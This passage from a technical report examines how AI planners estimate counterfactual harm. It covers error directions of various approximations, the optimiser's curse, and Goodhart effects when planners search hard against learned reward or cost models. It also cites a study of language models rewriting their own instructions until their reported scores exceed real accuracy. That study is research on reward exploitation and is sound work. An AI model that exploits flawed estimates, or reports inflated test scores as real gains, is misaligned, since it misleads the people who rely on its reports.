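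There is also a formula for the minimum. Someone whose utility falls from $v$ to $u$ drops below every level between the two. Expected harm is therefore the share of people whom the action puts below level $t$, added up over all levels. Let $F_a(t)$ and $F_{\bar a}(t)$ be the shares with utility at or below $t$ under the action and the default. Applying the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds at each level gives

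$$\int\max\{0,\,F_a(t)-F_{\bar a}(t)\}\,dt\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[h]\;\le\;\int\min\{F_a(t),\,1-F_{\bar a}(t)\}\,dt$$

Harm is at its lower limit if everyone keeps the same rank under the action as under the default, and at its upper limit if the ranks are reversed. The lower limit is zero whenever the action is at least as good as the default at every rank, so a planner that assumes rank preservation will calculate zero harm for many beneficial actions.

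The result depends on ranking people by utility. A model that preserves their rank on something else, such as a blood measurement that is unhealthy at both extremes, need not give the minimum harm. The minimum also depends on what the planner knows about each patient. In the earlier blood marker example, assuming rank preservation across all patients together gives zero harm, but assuming it separately for patients with and without the marker gives 5%, because treatment 2 lowers survival among those with the marker.

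The Gumbel-max model also gives the least expected harm when there are only two outcomes, because it then reduces to comparing a single noise value with a threshold. With three or more outcomes, it can exceed this minimum. Suppose 30% of patients have a bad outcome, 30% a middling one and 40% a good one under the default, and the action changes these shares to 20%, 40% and 40%. The shares can change this way without any patient ending up worse off, but the Gumbel-max model moves some patients from the good outcome to the middling one.

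### How much depends on the correlation

Normally distributed outcomes show how strongly the estimate depends on this assumption. Suppose an action raises the average outcome by $g$, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of the difference between a person's two outcomes. Li and colleagues derive the expected harm as

$$\mathbb{E}[h]=s\,\varphi\!\left(\frac gs\right)-g\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac gs\right)$$

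where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution. They point out that sharing one noise term between the actions, even if each action scales it differently, amounts to assuming a correlation of 1. Richens and colleagues used that special case of the formula for the investment and the drug dose.

Take an average gain of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 under both actions, so that $s^2=8(1-\rho)$ at correlation $\rho$.

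| Assumed correlation | Harm rate | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 40% | 1.15 |
| 0 | 36% | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 13% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 |

As the correlation rises, the harm rate falls slowly at first and then steeply near 1. A planner that assumes a correlation of 1 when the true value is 0.9 therefore misses harm to 13% of people, even though its assumption is nearly right. The expected harm of 0.06 indicates that most of these losses are small.

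### Why the harm rate can behave differently

Rank preservation doesn't always give the lowest harm rate. Suppose the outcomes 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely under the default, and 0, 1 and 2 are equally likely under the action. The table shows two ways to pair them.

| Default outcome | Outcome if people keep their rank | Outcome under another pairing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 |
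| Harm rate | 100% | 33% |
| Expected harm | 1 | 1 |

If people keep their rank, everyone loses 1. In the other pairing, one person in three loses 3 and nobody else is affected. Expected harm is the same in both pairings, but the harm rate is three times as high under rank preservation. Kallus's general bounds put the possible harm rate in this example between one third and 100%, so rank preservation gives the highest possible rate.

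The proof by convexity doesn't apply to the harm rate, which counts a loss of 1 the same as a loss of 3, because a function that jumps from 0 to 1 isn't convex. With only two outcomes, every loss has the same size, so the two measures agree and rank preservation minimises both. For normal outcomes with equal spread, the effect of correlation depends on whether the action raises or lowers the average. If the action in the correlation table lowered the average by 1 instead of raising it, the harm rate would be 64% at a correlation of 0 and 100% at a correlation of 1.

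### Searches that stop short of the worst case

Causal expectation-maximisation gives an inner approximation, so the highest harm it finds can't exceed the true worst case. A planner that uses this figure as an upper limit will therefore underestimate the worst case unless the two are equal. In the earlier example with treatment 2, two runs stopped at 18.5%, while the data allow up to 20%.

If the results are spread evenly over the true range, the highest of $k$ results falls short of the top by an average of $1/(k+1)$ of the range's width. For treatment 2, 20 runs would give an average upper end of about 19%. The shortfall can be much larger when the results cluster. If only 1% of random starts lead to a harm rate above some level, 100 runs will all fail to find a rate above that level 37% of the time.

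An upper end that is too low as a worst case may still exceed the actual harm. In that example, the true harm rate of treatment 2 is 10%, so even 18.5% is an overestimate. The serious failures occur when the true value lies near the top of the range, where the search rarely reaches.

Zaffalon and colleagues tested this method using the root mean square of the errors at the two ends of the range, divided by the range's width, which doesn't separate out errors at the upper end. If the lower end were exact, a typical error below 0.1 could still mean that the upper end was too low by as much as 14% of the width. In their medical network, the upper end for smoking was too low by about 7% of the width.

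### Rare harms in a finite sample

Random sampling has no bias on average, but it usually underestimates rare harms. Suppose an action kills one person in a million who would otherwise have lived, and the planner simulates 100,000 people. The probability that no death appears is

$$(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000}\approx e^{-0.1}\approx 0.90$$

In about 90% of simulations, the planner estimates zero harm. In another 9%, exactly one death occurs and the planner estimates ten deaths per million, ten times the true rate. These occasional overestimates keep the average correct, but a planner that runs the simulation once will probably estimate zero harm. If ten million people are then exposed to the action, about ten of them will die.

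The planner needs about three million draws for a 95% chance of seeing at least one death, and about 100 million to estimate the rate to within roughly 10%. It can also replace a count of zero with an upper confidence limit. After $m$ draws with no harm, the 95% limit is about $3/m$, or 30 per million for 100,000 draws. This limit will usually overestimate the rate.

Importance sampling needs far fewer draws if the planner knows what makes a case dangerous. Suppose the deaths come from an allergy that affects one person in a million. The planner can make half of the simulated patients allergic and give each a weight of two millionths to correct for this. About 50,000 of 100,000 draws would then be informative. But this doesn't help with an allergy that nobody included in the model.

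### Separate noise for each world

If a planner simulates the action and the default with separate random numbers, it treats their outcomes as independent. It will then calculate some harm even for an action identical to the default.

Suppose each person has a 50% chance of a good outcome and the action changes nothing. If the planner uses separate noise for the default and the action, the probability of a good outcome under the default and a bad one under the action is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The planner therefore calculates that an action with no effect harms a quarter of people. Kallus uses the same figures to show that a zero average effect is compatible with harm to a quarter of the population. The data fit both no harm and harm to a quarter of people, so estimating harm correctly requires information about whether the noise is shared.

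Richens and colleagues had to deal with this problem in their proofs, which use models with independent outcomes. Their definition makes an exception when the two actions are the same, so the default never counts as harmful compared with itself. The exception doesn't cover actions close to the default, such as a dose of one milligram when the default is none. If the two outcomes are independent, even the smallest change can incur nearly the full penalty of 0.25.

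For the investment example, the table compares the expected harm with shared market noise and with separate noise for each world.

| Action | Shared noise | Separate noise |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the investment alone | $0 | $56 |
| Make the trade that adds $10 | $0 | $52 |
| Double the stake | $8 | $48 |

Using separate noise overstates the harm of all three actions and reverses their ranking. Doubling the stake is the only action that can make Alice worse off, but it now looks the least harmful. Overestimating harm is therefore not always safe, because the error can be larger for some actions than for others.

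Assuming independence can overstate or understate harm, depending on the true coupling. Under independence, the share of people who fall below a level $t$ under the action but above it under the default is $F_a(t)(1-F_{\bar a}(t))$. The true share is smaller, and independence overstates harm, if people who do well under one action tend to do well under the other. This is often plausible, since healthier patients tend to do better whatever the doctor does. But if the patients who do best untreated tend to do worst on a drug, the true share is larger and independence understates harm.

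Independence is a common assumption. Richens and colleagues describe it as standard when clinical researchers treat harm as a risk by comparing rates of bad outcomes between treated and untreated groups. Prior-fitted networks that learn one outcome per simulated person make the same assumption. A simulator can avoid it by reusing the same random numbers for each action. The programmer must make sure each number is still used for the same event, because if one action uses an extra random number, every later event may receive a different one.

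### The positive part of a noisy average

Some calculations average the outcomes first and count a loss only if the average falls. Kallus's lower bound on the harm rate does this by adding up the losses of groups that do worse on average. If a planner estimates each group's average from a limited sample and then discards the gains, it will count some random errors as harm.

Suppose a drug has no average effect in any group of patients, and survival is 50% with or without it. If each group has 25 treated and 25 untreated patients, the difference between the two observed survival rates has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. Survival will seem worse with the drug in about half of the groups and better in the other half. If gains are counted as zero, the average loss across all groups is about 5.6 percentage points, so the data would seem to prove that the drug harms at least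 one patient in 18.

In general, if the true difference is zero and its estimate is normally distributed with standard deviation $\tau/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the sample size for each group, the average error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\hat m\}\big]=\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{2\pi n}}$$

Here $\hat m$ is the estimated loss. Quadrupling the size of each group halves the error, but adding groups doesn't reduce it. The error is largest when the true difference is zero and shrinks quickly as the difference moves away from zero. By Jensen's inequality, an unbiased estimate of the average always leads to a figure that is too high or exactly right.

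Nested sampling creates the same error in simulations. An outer loop draws patient types, and an inner loop estimates the average loss for each type. Running only a few inner simulations saves time but makes harmless actions look harmful, and adding more outer draws doesn't correct this. This report's harm formula avoids the problem because it compares two outcomes of one case before averaging.

Splitting the sample reverses the direction of the error. The planner uses one half of the data to decide which groups lose and the other half to measure how much they lose. If $m$ is a group's true average loss and $\hat m_1$ and $\hat m_2$ are independent unbiased estimates, then

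$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat m_2\,\mathbf 1\{\hat m_1>0\}\big]=m\,P(\hat m_1>0)\;\le\;\max\{0,m\}$$

where $\mathbf 1\{\hat m_1>0\}$ equals 1 if the first estimate shows a loss and 0 otherwise. This average is too low or exactly right, which is also the direction of error in Kallus's estimator when it misjudges which groups lose. Computing both versions therefore gives two estimates whose averages lie on either side of the truth.

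### Worst-case bounds

A planner can also use the largest harm that the outcome distributions allow. If the distributions are correct, this figure can't be too low. Richens and colleagues suggest using it when the causal model is unknown.

The bound can greatly overstate harm. Kallus gives the example of a website where half of users click a link under both the old design and a new one. If the same users click under both designs, the change affects nobody. If each user's responses to the two designs are independent, a quarter of users stop clicking, and in the worst case half do. A worst-case planner therefore assigns a harm rate of 50% to any redesign that leaves the click rate at 50%, however small the change.

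The formula has to be applied correctly for the bound to hold. For a patient who has died on a drug, the chance of having survived untreated is at most

$$\min\left\{1,\;\frac{P(\text{survive untreated})}{P(\text{die on the drug})}\right\}$$

Richens and colleagues print this ratio upside down. With the figures for treatment 2, the printed version gives 0.4, which is below the true probability of 0.5. The corrected ratio is 2.5, so the bound is capped at 1. Their bound on the harm rate before treatment doesn't have this error.

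The bound can also fail if the data misrepresent the population. Zaffalon and colleagues constructed an example using hypothetical records of 700 patients. By a published formula, at most 1.5% of patients would recover only if treated, but in their alternative model the true figure is 15%. That model would almost never produce such records, although they say it quite plausibly could have. It gives untreated women a 53% chance of recovery and treated women a 47% chance, while in the records 13 of 120 untreated women and 1 of 110 treated women recovered. Their warning still applies to small samples, in which the observed rates may be far from the true ones.

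### The two treatments compared

The table shows how these errors affect a choice between the two drugs. For each of three approximations, it gives the expected harm of each drug and the option that a planner with a harm aversion of 2 would choose.

| Method | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| True causal model | 0 | 0.10 | Treatment 1 |
| Rank preservation | 0 | 0 | Either drug |
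| Independent outcomes | 0.10 | 0.10 | Either drug |
| Worst-case bound | 0.20 | 0.20 | No treatment |

Each approximation gives both treatments the same harm estimate because it uses only their survival rates, which are identical. Rank preservation gives the correct estimate for treatment 1 and independence gives the correct estimate for treatment 2, but survival rates alone are not enough to determine which method is correct for which treatment.

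With the worst-case bound, both drugs score 0.8 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.4, less than the 0.5 for doing nothing, so the planner treats nobody and survival falls from 80% to 50%. With rank preservation, both drugs score 0.8, and the planner may choose the one that kills 10% of patients who would have lived untreated.

### How little has been measured

Few experiments compare estimated harm with true harm. The comparison requires knowing the outcome under both actions in each case, which is rarely possible outside a simulator, and even simulator studies usually don't report it. Li and colleagues, for example, report how much harm their learned policies caused but not how far the estimated penalties were from the truth. Their simulations also add the same noise under both actions and assume a correlation of 1, so they can't show what happens when the assumed correlation is wrong.

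Mathematical arguments therefore establish the direction of each error in the final table, but not its size in realistic models. The table refers to expected harm and assumes correct outcome distributions unless otherwise noted.

| Method | Direction of error | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| One average prediction per case | Too low or exact | Exact if the default could not have been both better and worse than what happened |
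| One most likely prediction per case | Either | Depends on which outcome is more likely |
| Rank preservation | Too low or exact | Ranks must refer to utility; the harm rate can be too high |
| Upper end of an inner approximation | At or below the true worst case | May still exceed the actual harm |
| Random sampling of a rare harm | Usually too low, correct on average | Too few draws to expect even one harmful case |
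| Separate noise for each world | Too high | People who do well under one action tend to do well under the other; too low if the reverse holds |
| Positive part of a noisy average | Too high on average | Largest when the true difference is near zero; splitting the sample reverses the direction |
| Worst-case bound | Too high or exact | Can be too low if the data misrepresent the population |

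## What happens when a planner optimises against an estimate of harm?

A planner usually estimates the harm of many plans and then carries out the one that looks best. Even if the estimate for every plan is right on average, the estimate for the chosen plan tends to be too low, because a plan is more likely to look safest if the planner has underestimated its harm.

### The optimiser's curse

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that people who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if none of the estimates is biased. The paper also gave this effect its name.

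Suppose a planner picks the plan with the lowest estimated harm from 100 plans, each with a true expected harm of 0.10. The errors in its estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.02. The smallest of 100 normal draws is on average about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the chosen plan's estimate averages about 0.05, half its true expected harm.

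The average gap is $\sigma\kappa_N$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors and $\kappa_N$ is the average maximum of $N$ standard normal draws. The table shows the average lowest estimate when every plan has a true harm of 0.10.

| Number of plans | $\kappa_N$ | $\sigma=0.01$ | $\sigma=0.02$ | $\sigma=0.03$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.085 | 0.069 | 0.054 |
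| 100 | 2.51 | 0.075 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.068 | 0.035 | 0.003 |

Doubling the error doubles the gap, but the number of plans matters much less. For very large $N$, $\kappa_N$ grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln N}$.

If the errors of each pair of plans have correlation $r$, the gap shrinks to $\sigma\sqrt{1-r}\,\kappa_N$. It vanishes at $r=1$, when all plans share the same error and are therefore ranked correctly. A shared error can still mislead a planner that compares the plans with the default action, whose harm is zero by definition. If every plan looks safer than it is, the planner may choose one when it should have kept to the default.

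When all plans are equally harmful, the planner is wrong about the harm but loses nothing by its choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes an overstated estimate from a wrong choice. Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for both in a correction to their paper, for three options whose estimates have a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the average disappointment (the chosen option's estimated value minus its true value) is 0.85. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54, and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. At two standard deviations, the figures are 0.21 and 92%.

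### How harm aversion strengthens the effect

A planner that maximises harm-penalised utility multiplies its errors about harm by $\lambda$. Suppose the 100 plans still have a true harm of 0.10 each, but their utilities vary with a standard deviation of $\tau=0.1$, and the planner knows the utilities exactly. Its scores then have a standard deviation of $S=\sqrt{\tau^2+\lambda^2\sigma^2}$. If everything is normally distributed, the chosen plan has on average

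$$\text{extra utility}=\frac{\tau^2}{S}\,\kappa_N,\qquad\text{underestimate of harm}=\frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{S}\,\kappa_N$$

The extra utility is measured against the average plan. With $\sigma=0.02$, the results are as follows.

| Harm aversion | Extra utility | Estimated harm | True harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.251 | 0.100 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.246 | 0.090 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.112 | 0.055 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.013 | 0.050 | 0.10 |

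At a harm aversion of 100, the planner gives up almost all the available utility to avoid differences in harm that don't exist.

### Learned costs in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its policy by trial and error. Constrained versions also limit the total cost, such as the number of steps a robot spends in a hazardous area. A network called a cost critic predicts the future cost of each action. When the policy exceeds the limit, training moves it towards actions with low predicted costs, which favours actions whose costs the critic underestimates. The critic also learns partly from its own predictions for later states, so an underestimate can spread.

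Researchers knew of the problem before 2025. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, trained a critic to err on the side of caution and analysed the resulting trade-off between safety and policy improvement. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared the costs predicted by a standard algorithm that reuses old data with average costs over 100 test episodes. They found that the algorithm severely underestimated costs and frequently violated the limit.

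Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) found the same error in two other widely used algorithms in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*. They treated averages over 1,000 episodes as the true costs. Their remedy stores unsafe states in a memory and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. In eight simulated tasks, each with six random seeds and ten million training steps, it brought the estimates close to the true costs and substantially reduced violations, with rewards similar to those of rival methods.

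Gao and colleagues then replaced the memory with a constant added to every cost. Rewards fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. A constant raises all estimates equally, so it doesn't correct the critic's mistake of ranking some unsafe states as safe.

### When more search makes outcomes worse

If all estimates have independent errors of the same size, a larger search widens the gap between estimated and true harm without raising true harm on average. But a larger search can reach unfamiliar plans, which may be more harmful and harder to assess.

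Suppose familiar plans have a true harm of 0.10 and an error of 0.01, while unfamiliar plans have a true harm of 0.20 and an error of 0.05. The planner considers equal numbers of each and picks the plan with the lowest estimated harm.

| Plans of each kind | Estimated harm of chosen plan | Chance it is unfamiliar | Average true harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.083 | 10% | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.066 | 46% | 0.15 |
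| 1,000 | 0.038 | 98% | 0.20 |

Estimated harm falls by more than half while true harm nearly doubles.

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, give an exact condition for planners that weight plans exponentially by their scores. They state it for rewards. For harm, let $H$ be a plan's true harm and $\hat H$ its estimate, and let the planner give each plan a weight proportional to $e^{-\eta\hat H}$, so that a larger $\eta$ means a harder search. Then

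$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}[H]=-\mathrm{Cov}(H,\hat H)$$

where the average and the covariance use the current weights. Searching harder raises true harm exactly when, among the plans the planner now favours, those with lower estimates are more harmful.

Bakshi and Bose tested the effect on simulated robots, using reward models trained on comparisons between pairs of recorded movements. Their planner starts from a policy copied from earlier data, samples 256 variations of its plan and averages them, giving more weight to those with higher scores. A hard search puts nearly all the weight on the few highest-scoring variations. The table gives the true return (higher is better).

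| Task and source of comparisons | Copied policy, no search | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer, human | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Open a drawer, 500 synthetic | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Slide a plate, 500 synthetic | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |
| Two-legged runner, human | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| One-legged hopper, human | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |

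With a reward model trained on human comparisons, gentle search opened the drawer in all 20 runs and hard search opened it in none. The model had agreed with 97% of the comparisons held back for testing, so the usual accuracy check did not reveal the problem. The planner needed to rank plans that were close together, and the one person who made the comparisons could not tell the two apart in 55 of the 300 pairs. The hopper's return fell even with the true reward, so part of its loss came from the planner itself. Harder search helped on a fifth task, opening a window.

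Other studies used world models, networks that predict the results of actions. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tracked plans for moving through a maze from 720 starting points. The true distance from the target, measured in the model's internal units, was 25.3 at the start, 23.0 after 10 rounds of optimisation, 22.8 after 30 and 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling, and the gap between the two nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

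In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a planner's search four times larger. On a block-pushing task, where prediction errors were small, successes rose from 62 to 70 out of 96. On robot-arm tasks with larger errors, predicted cost fell in 108 of 112 cases, but successes went from 45 to 43. With a second world model, successes rose from 68 to 70 on the block-pushing task and from 27 to 34 on the robot-arm tasks, although the latter gain could be due to chance.

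Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, directly measured safety violations by simulated robots that had to reach goals without touching hazards. The planners used the same learned models and had equal computing time. One that refined a sampled plan by mathematical optimisation had violations in 21% of episodes, against 25% for two planners that relied on sampling alone. The difference could be due to chance, but the stronger optimiser showed no sign of exploiting the model more than the others.

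### Remedies and their costs

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate towards what one would expect before seeing it. If true harm varies across plans with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau_h$, the adjusted estimate is

$$m+\frac{\tau_h^2}{\tau_h^2+\sigma^2}\,(\hat H-m)$$

In the example with equally harmful plans, $\tau_h=0$, so every estimate becomes 0.10. A planner with a harm aversion of 100 then chooses by utility alone and recovers the full 0.251. The adjustment takes almost no computation, but it needs reliable values for $m$, $\tau_h$ and $\sigma$.

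A planner with a fully specified model can make every estimate accurate enough by using more draws. By Hoeffding's inequality, 87,522 draws per plan keep all of a million estimates within 0.01 with 95% confidence, so the same error bound holds whichever plan the planner chooses. Testing every plan on the same simulated cases often helps too, because the plans then share part of their error. More draws can't correct errors in the model itself.

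Wu and colleagues penalised uncertainty by training several cost critics and using their average prediction plus a multiple of their standard deviation. A larger multiple generally reduced costs, but too large a multiple also reduced rewards. They tested the method on an advertising platform, with a limit based on advertisers' return on investment. In the fourth week, it brought in more than twice the payments of the best rival method and had a violation rate of 17.3%, compared with the rival's 19.5%.

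Critics trained on the same data can make the same mistakes, which can't be detected from their disagreement. Bakshi and Bose found that disagreement among five reward models understated the true spread of errors by a factor of up to 2.8. Subtracting this disagreement from the score raised the return of hard search from 504 to 801 on the drawer with synthetic comparisons, but on the plate the return was 406 with the correction and 436 without it.

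A safety margin is a simpler form of caution. When Younger required the robot to stay 0.5 metres from hazards, violations on the easier course fell from 57% to 7%, but the return fell to 0.6 from a peak of 1.9 at a margin of 0.1 metres. On the harder course, increasing the margin from 0.2 to 0.5 metres raised violations from 13% to 43%, and the planner more often failed to find a nearby plan that met the requirement.

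In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep the version with the highest test score. The final score exceeded accuracy on new questions by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 test questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Checking the starting and final versions on a separate set of 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain. This check took a tenth as many evaluations as the 16-question search, but the typical error in a single report was still about 6 points.

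A separate check corrects the reported figure but does not necessarily improve the choice. Hu and Tang also tried choosing a version on half of the questions and keeping it only if it did better on the other half too. Final accuracy was 1.6 points lower than when they kept the highest-scoring version, a difference that could be due to chance.

**Limiting the search.** If a reward model's errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across the candidate plans, Bakshi and Bose prove that the true gain from choosing among them is at least

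$$\text{estimated gain}-\sigma\sqrt{\frac Nk-1}$$

where the planner spreads its weight equally over the best $k$ of $N$ plans. For the single best of 256, the estimated gain must exceed about $16\sigma$ to guarantee any improvement. For the best 64 it must exceed only $1.7\sigma$, although averaging over more plans also lowers the estimated gain.

They turned this result into a rule that sets how hard the planner searches after someone has ranked 100 pairs of candidate plans. With perfectly accurate rankings, the robot succeeded in every run on the drawer and the plate and kept 86% to 94% of the copied policy's return. The rule also gave up some of the gains from a harder search on the window task. When the pairs were ranked by a person whose comparisons had trained the reward model, the drawer opened in only five of ten runs. That person had called about 70% of the pairs ties, and the remaining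 pairs were easier, which made the reward model look more accurate than it was. After a correction for the ties, the drawer opened in all ten runs. Even so, a check by the same person can't detect a bias they share with the reward model.

Limiting the search can also improve results. Liu and colleagues trained a network to propose plans like those in past data, then used the world model to pick the best of 100 proposals without optimising it further. This gave a true distance of 20.2, better than any amount of optimisation had achieved in the maze test. Jia and colleagues took the 30 most relevant demonstrations for each of 168 robot-arm tasks. Averaging the demonstrations solved 127 tasks, while using a world model to choose among them solved at most 87. Both methods need good examples to start from.

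New data from the plans that the search favours can correct the estimates. When Bakshi and Bose collected half of their 500 synthetic comparisons from the planner's own movements, the return on the drawer task under hard search rose from 504 to 834. Penalising uncertainty as well raised it to 975, above the copied policy's return. When the estimate concerns safety, however, collecting such data may mean carrying out dangerous plans.

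### Ordinary costs and counterfactual harm

These experiments measured ordinary costs, returns or test scores. None estimated what would have happened in the same case under a default action, so they don't show that more search raises counterfactual harm. The mathematics of selection applies to any noisy estimate, including one of counterfactual harm, but the size of the effect in realistic models is unknown.

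One counterfactual error is to assume rank preservation, which makes a planner assign the same harm to every drug with the same survival rate. A larger search among such drugs neither favours nor avoids the most harmful one. Checking the chosen drug on a second sample doesn't help, because the check makes the same assumption about how the two outcomes are linked.

Selection error arises when a planner searches for the worst case of each plan and then picks the plan with the lowest result. Suppose 100 plans each have a harm rate that could be anywhere from zero to 20%, and the planner runs causal expectation-maximisation 20 times for each. If the results are spread evenly over that range, the highest harm rate found for a typical plan averages 19%. For the plan the planner picks, it averages only about 15.5%, because that is the plan whose search fell furthest short of the true limit of 20%.

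## Which approximations keep a safety guarantee?

An inexact estimate of harm can still support a safety guarantee if the maximum size of its error and the direction of that error are known. Exactly what must be known depends on whether the planner rejects every action whose estimated harm exceeds a fixed limit, or ranks actions by harm-penalised utility and chooses the best.

### Limits and rankings

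An upper bound on harm is enough to enforce a limit. An action that harms at most 15% of patients respects a 15% limit, even if its true harm rate is much lower. The highest harm rate in an inner approximation doesn't guarantee that the limit is met, because the true worst case may be higher.

Ranking actions by their upper bounds is less reliable. Suppose a hospital has blood marker data for treatment 2 but only overall survival rates for treatment 1.

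| | True harm rate | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Treatment 2 | 10% | 5% | 15% |

A limit of 15% allows treatment 2 and rules out treatment 1. The hospital stays within its limit, since treatment 2 harms 10% of patients. But treatment 1 saves just as many people and harms nobody, and the hospital has ruled it out only because it knows less about that drug.

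Rankings need estimates with small errors in both directions. Let $H(a)$ be the expected harm of action $a$, $\hat H(a)$ its estimate and $u(a)$ its expected utility, which the planner knows. Suppose every estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, and the planner prefers $a$ to an action $b$ that is at least as useful. Then

$$u(a)-\lambda\hat H(a)\ge u(b)-\lambda\hat H(b)\quad\text{and}\quad u(b)\ge u(a)\quad\Rightarrow\quad\hat H(a)\le\hat H(b)$$

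$$H(a)\;\le\;\hat H(a)+\epsilon\;\le\;\hat H(b)+\epsilon\;\le\;H(b)+2\epsilon$$

The preferred action is therefore at most $2\epsilon$ more harmful than the other, at any level of harm aversion. Setting $\epsilon=0$ gives Theorem 2 of Richens and colleagues, which assumes exact calculation. If each utility is also uncertain by up to $\epsilon_U$, the limit becomes $2\epsilon+2\epsilon_U/\lambda$.

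A planner with a fully specified model can make $\epsilon$ small by sampling. With 95% confidence, 41,471 draws keep all 100 harm estimates within 0.01 of their true values, so the planner never prefers an action that is more than 0.02 more harmful than an equally useful one. More draws won't reduce $\epsilon$ if the data are consistent with a wide range of possible harm.

Either kind of guarantee has to cover every action the planner might choose. If 100 upper bounds on harm each fail independently with probability 5%, at least one fails with probability 99.4%, and a planner looking for low harm tends to pick an action whose bound is too low. Allowing each bound a failure probability of only 0.05% keeps the chance of any failure to at most 5%. The harm theorem of Li, Wu and Shi doesn't provide such a limit, because it only measures the distance from an ideal policy that may itself do considerable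 harm.

### Making the optimisation easier

With a partly specified model, computing the exact upper bound on harm may require the polynomial program of Zhang and colleagues, which can take exponential time. A planner can instead drop some of the constraints and solve an easier problem. Every causal model that satisfied the original constraints still satisfies the remaining ones, so the upper bound cannot fall. The resulting range of harm contains the true range and is called an outer approximation.

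The harm rate in Bellot's blood pressure example involves products of unknown shares because the example assumes that the noise in survival is separate from the hidden trait behind drug taking and blood pressure. If we drop that assumption and let one hidden cause influence all three variables, the problem becomes a linear program. The highest harm rate is still 48%, but the range for the drug's average effect on survival widens from between −8 and 12 percentage points to between −48 and 52.

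*Partial Identifiability in Discrete Data With Measurement Error* (2020) describes a general procedure of this kind, which adds arrows to a causal diagram until the problem is linear. How loose the range becomes depends on how many arrows the procedure adds. *The Causal Marginal Polytope for Bounding Treatment Effects* (2022) also relaxes the problem by removing constraints.

Even a linear program can be too large to solve. Every linear program has a companion problem, its dual, and any solution that satisfies the dual's constraints gives a valid bound, though not always the tightest one. For treatment 2, everyone the drug harms would survive untreated, so the harm rate is at most 50%. They would also die on the drug, so the rate is at most 20%. Each of these bounds corresponds to a solution of the dual. Stopping a search through dual solutions early leaves the upper bound too high, while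 stopping a search through causal models early leaves it too low. *Scalable Computation of Causal Bounds* (2023) uses the dual in a fast approximate method for problems too large to solve exactly, and its bounds always contain the exact ones.

Branch and bound divides the possible values of the unknowns into regions, calculates a bound for each and discards regions that can't contain the worst case. Autobounds, software by Guilherme Duarte and colleagues, applies this method to polynomial programs. According to *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models* (2026), it produces progressively tighter certified bounds, but the computation can grow rapidly with the number of variables and may fail to converge.

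### Estimates that stay conservative

All these bounds assume that the planner knows the outcome probabilities. Kallus designed an estimator for planners that have to learn them. The upper bound on the harm rate takes the smaller of two shares in each group, the share who would do well under the default and the share who would do badly under the action, and averages it across groups. If the estimator picks the wrong share for some group, it picks the larger one, so the bound is looser but still valid.

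In the blood marker example, the correct figures are 20% for patients with the marker and 10% for those without it, which average to an overall bound of 15%. Using the wrong figure for patients without the marker raises their figure to 20% and the overall bound to 20%. The same mistake for patients with the marker raises their figure to 90% and the overall bound to 50%.

In large samples, the bound remains valid if either the assignment probabilities or the estimated average outcomes are wrong, but not if both are. Kallus calls this property double validity. In a trial, researchers set the assignment probabilities themselves, which removes one of these two sources of error. The method needs only a few standard regressions.

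The main limitation is that the bound may be too wide to be useful. In a simulation by Kallus, the possible harm rate ranged from 0% to 50% when the recorded traits predicted nothing about people's outcomes. As the traits became more predictive, the range narrowed towards a single value of 25%.

### Limiting harm from decision support

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) sets a limit on the harm from software that narrows an expert's choices. In its experiments, people identified noisy images using 16 possible labels, and the software gave them a shorter list that they had to choose from. The list contained a classifier's top choice and every other label with a score of at least $1-\theta$, so a larger threshold $\theta$ gave a longer list, up to all 16 labels at $\theta=1$.

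The default here is the expert working alone. The software does harm when an expert who would have been right alone gives a wrong answer with the list, either because the list omits the correct label or because the expert chooses a different label from a list that includes it. Records of experts working alone show how often the list would have omitted a label that they got right, but they don't show how often the second kind of harm would occur.

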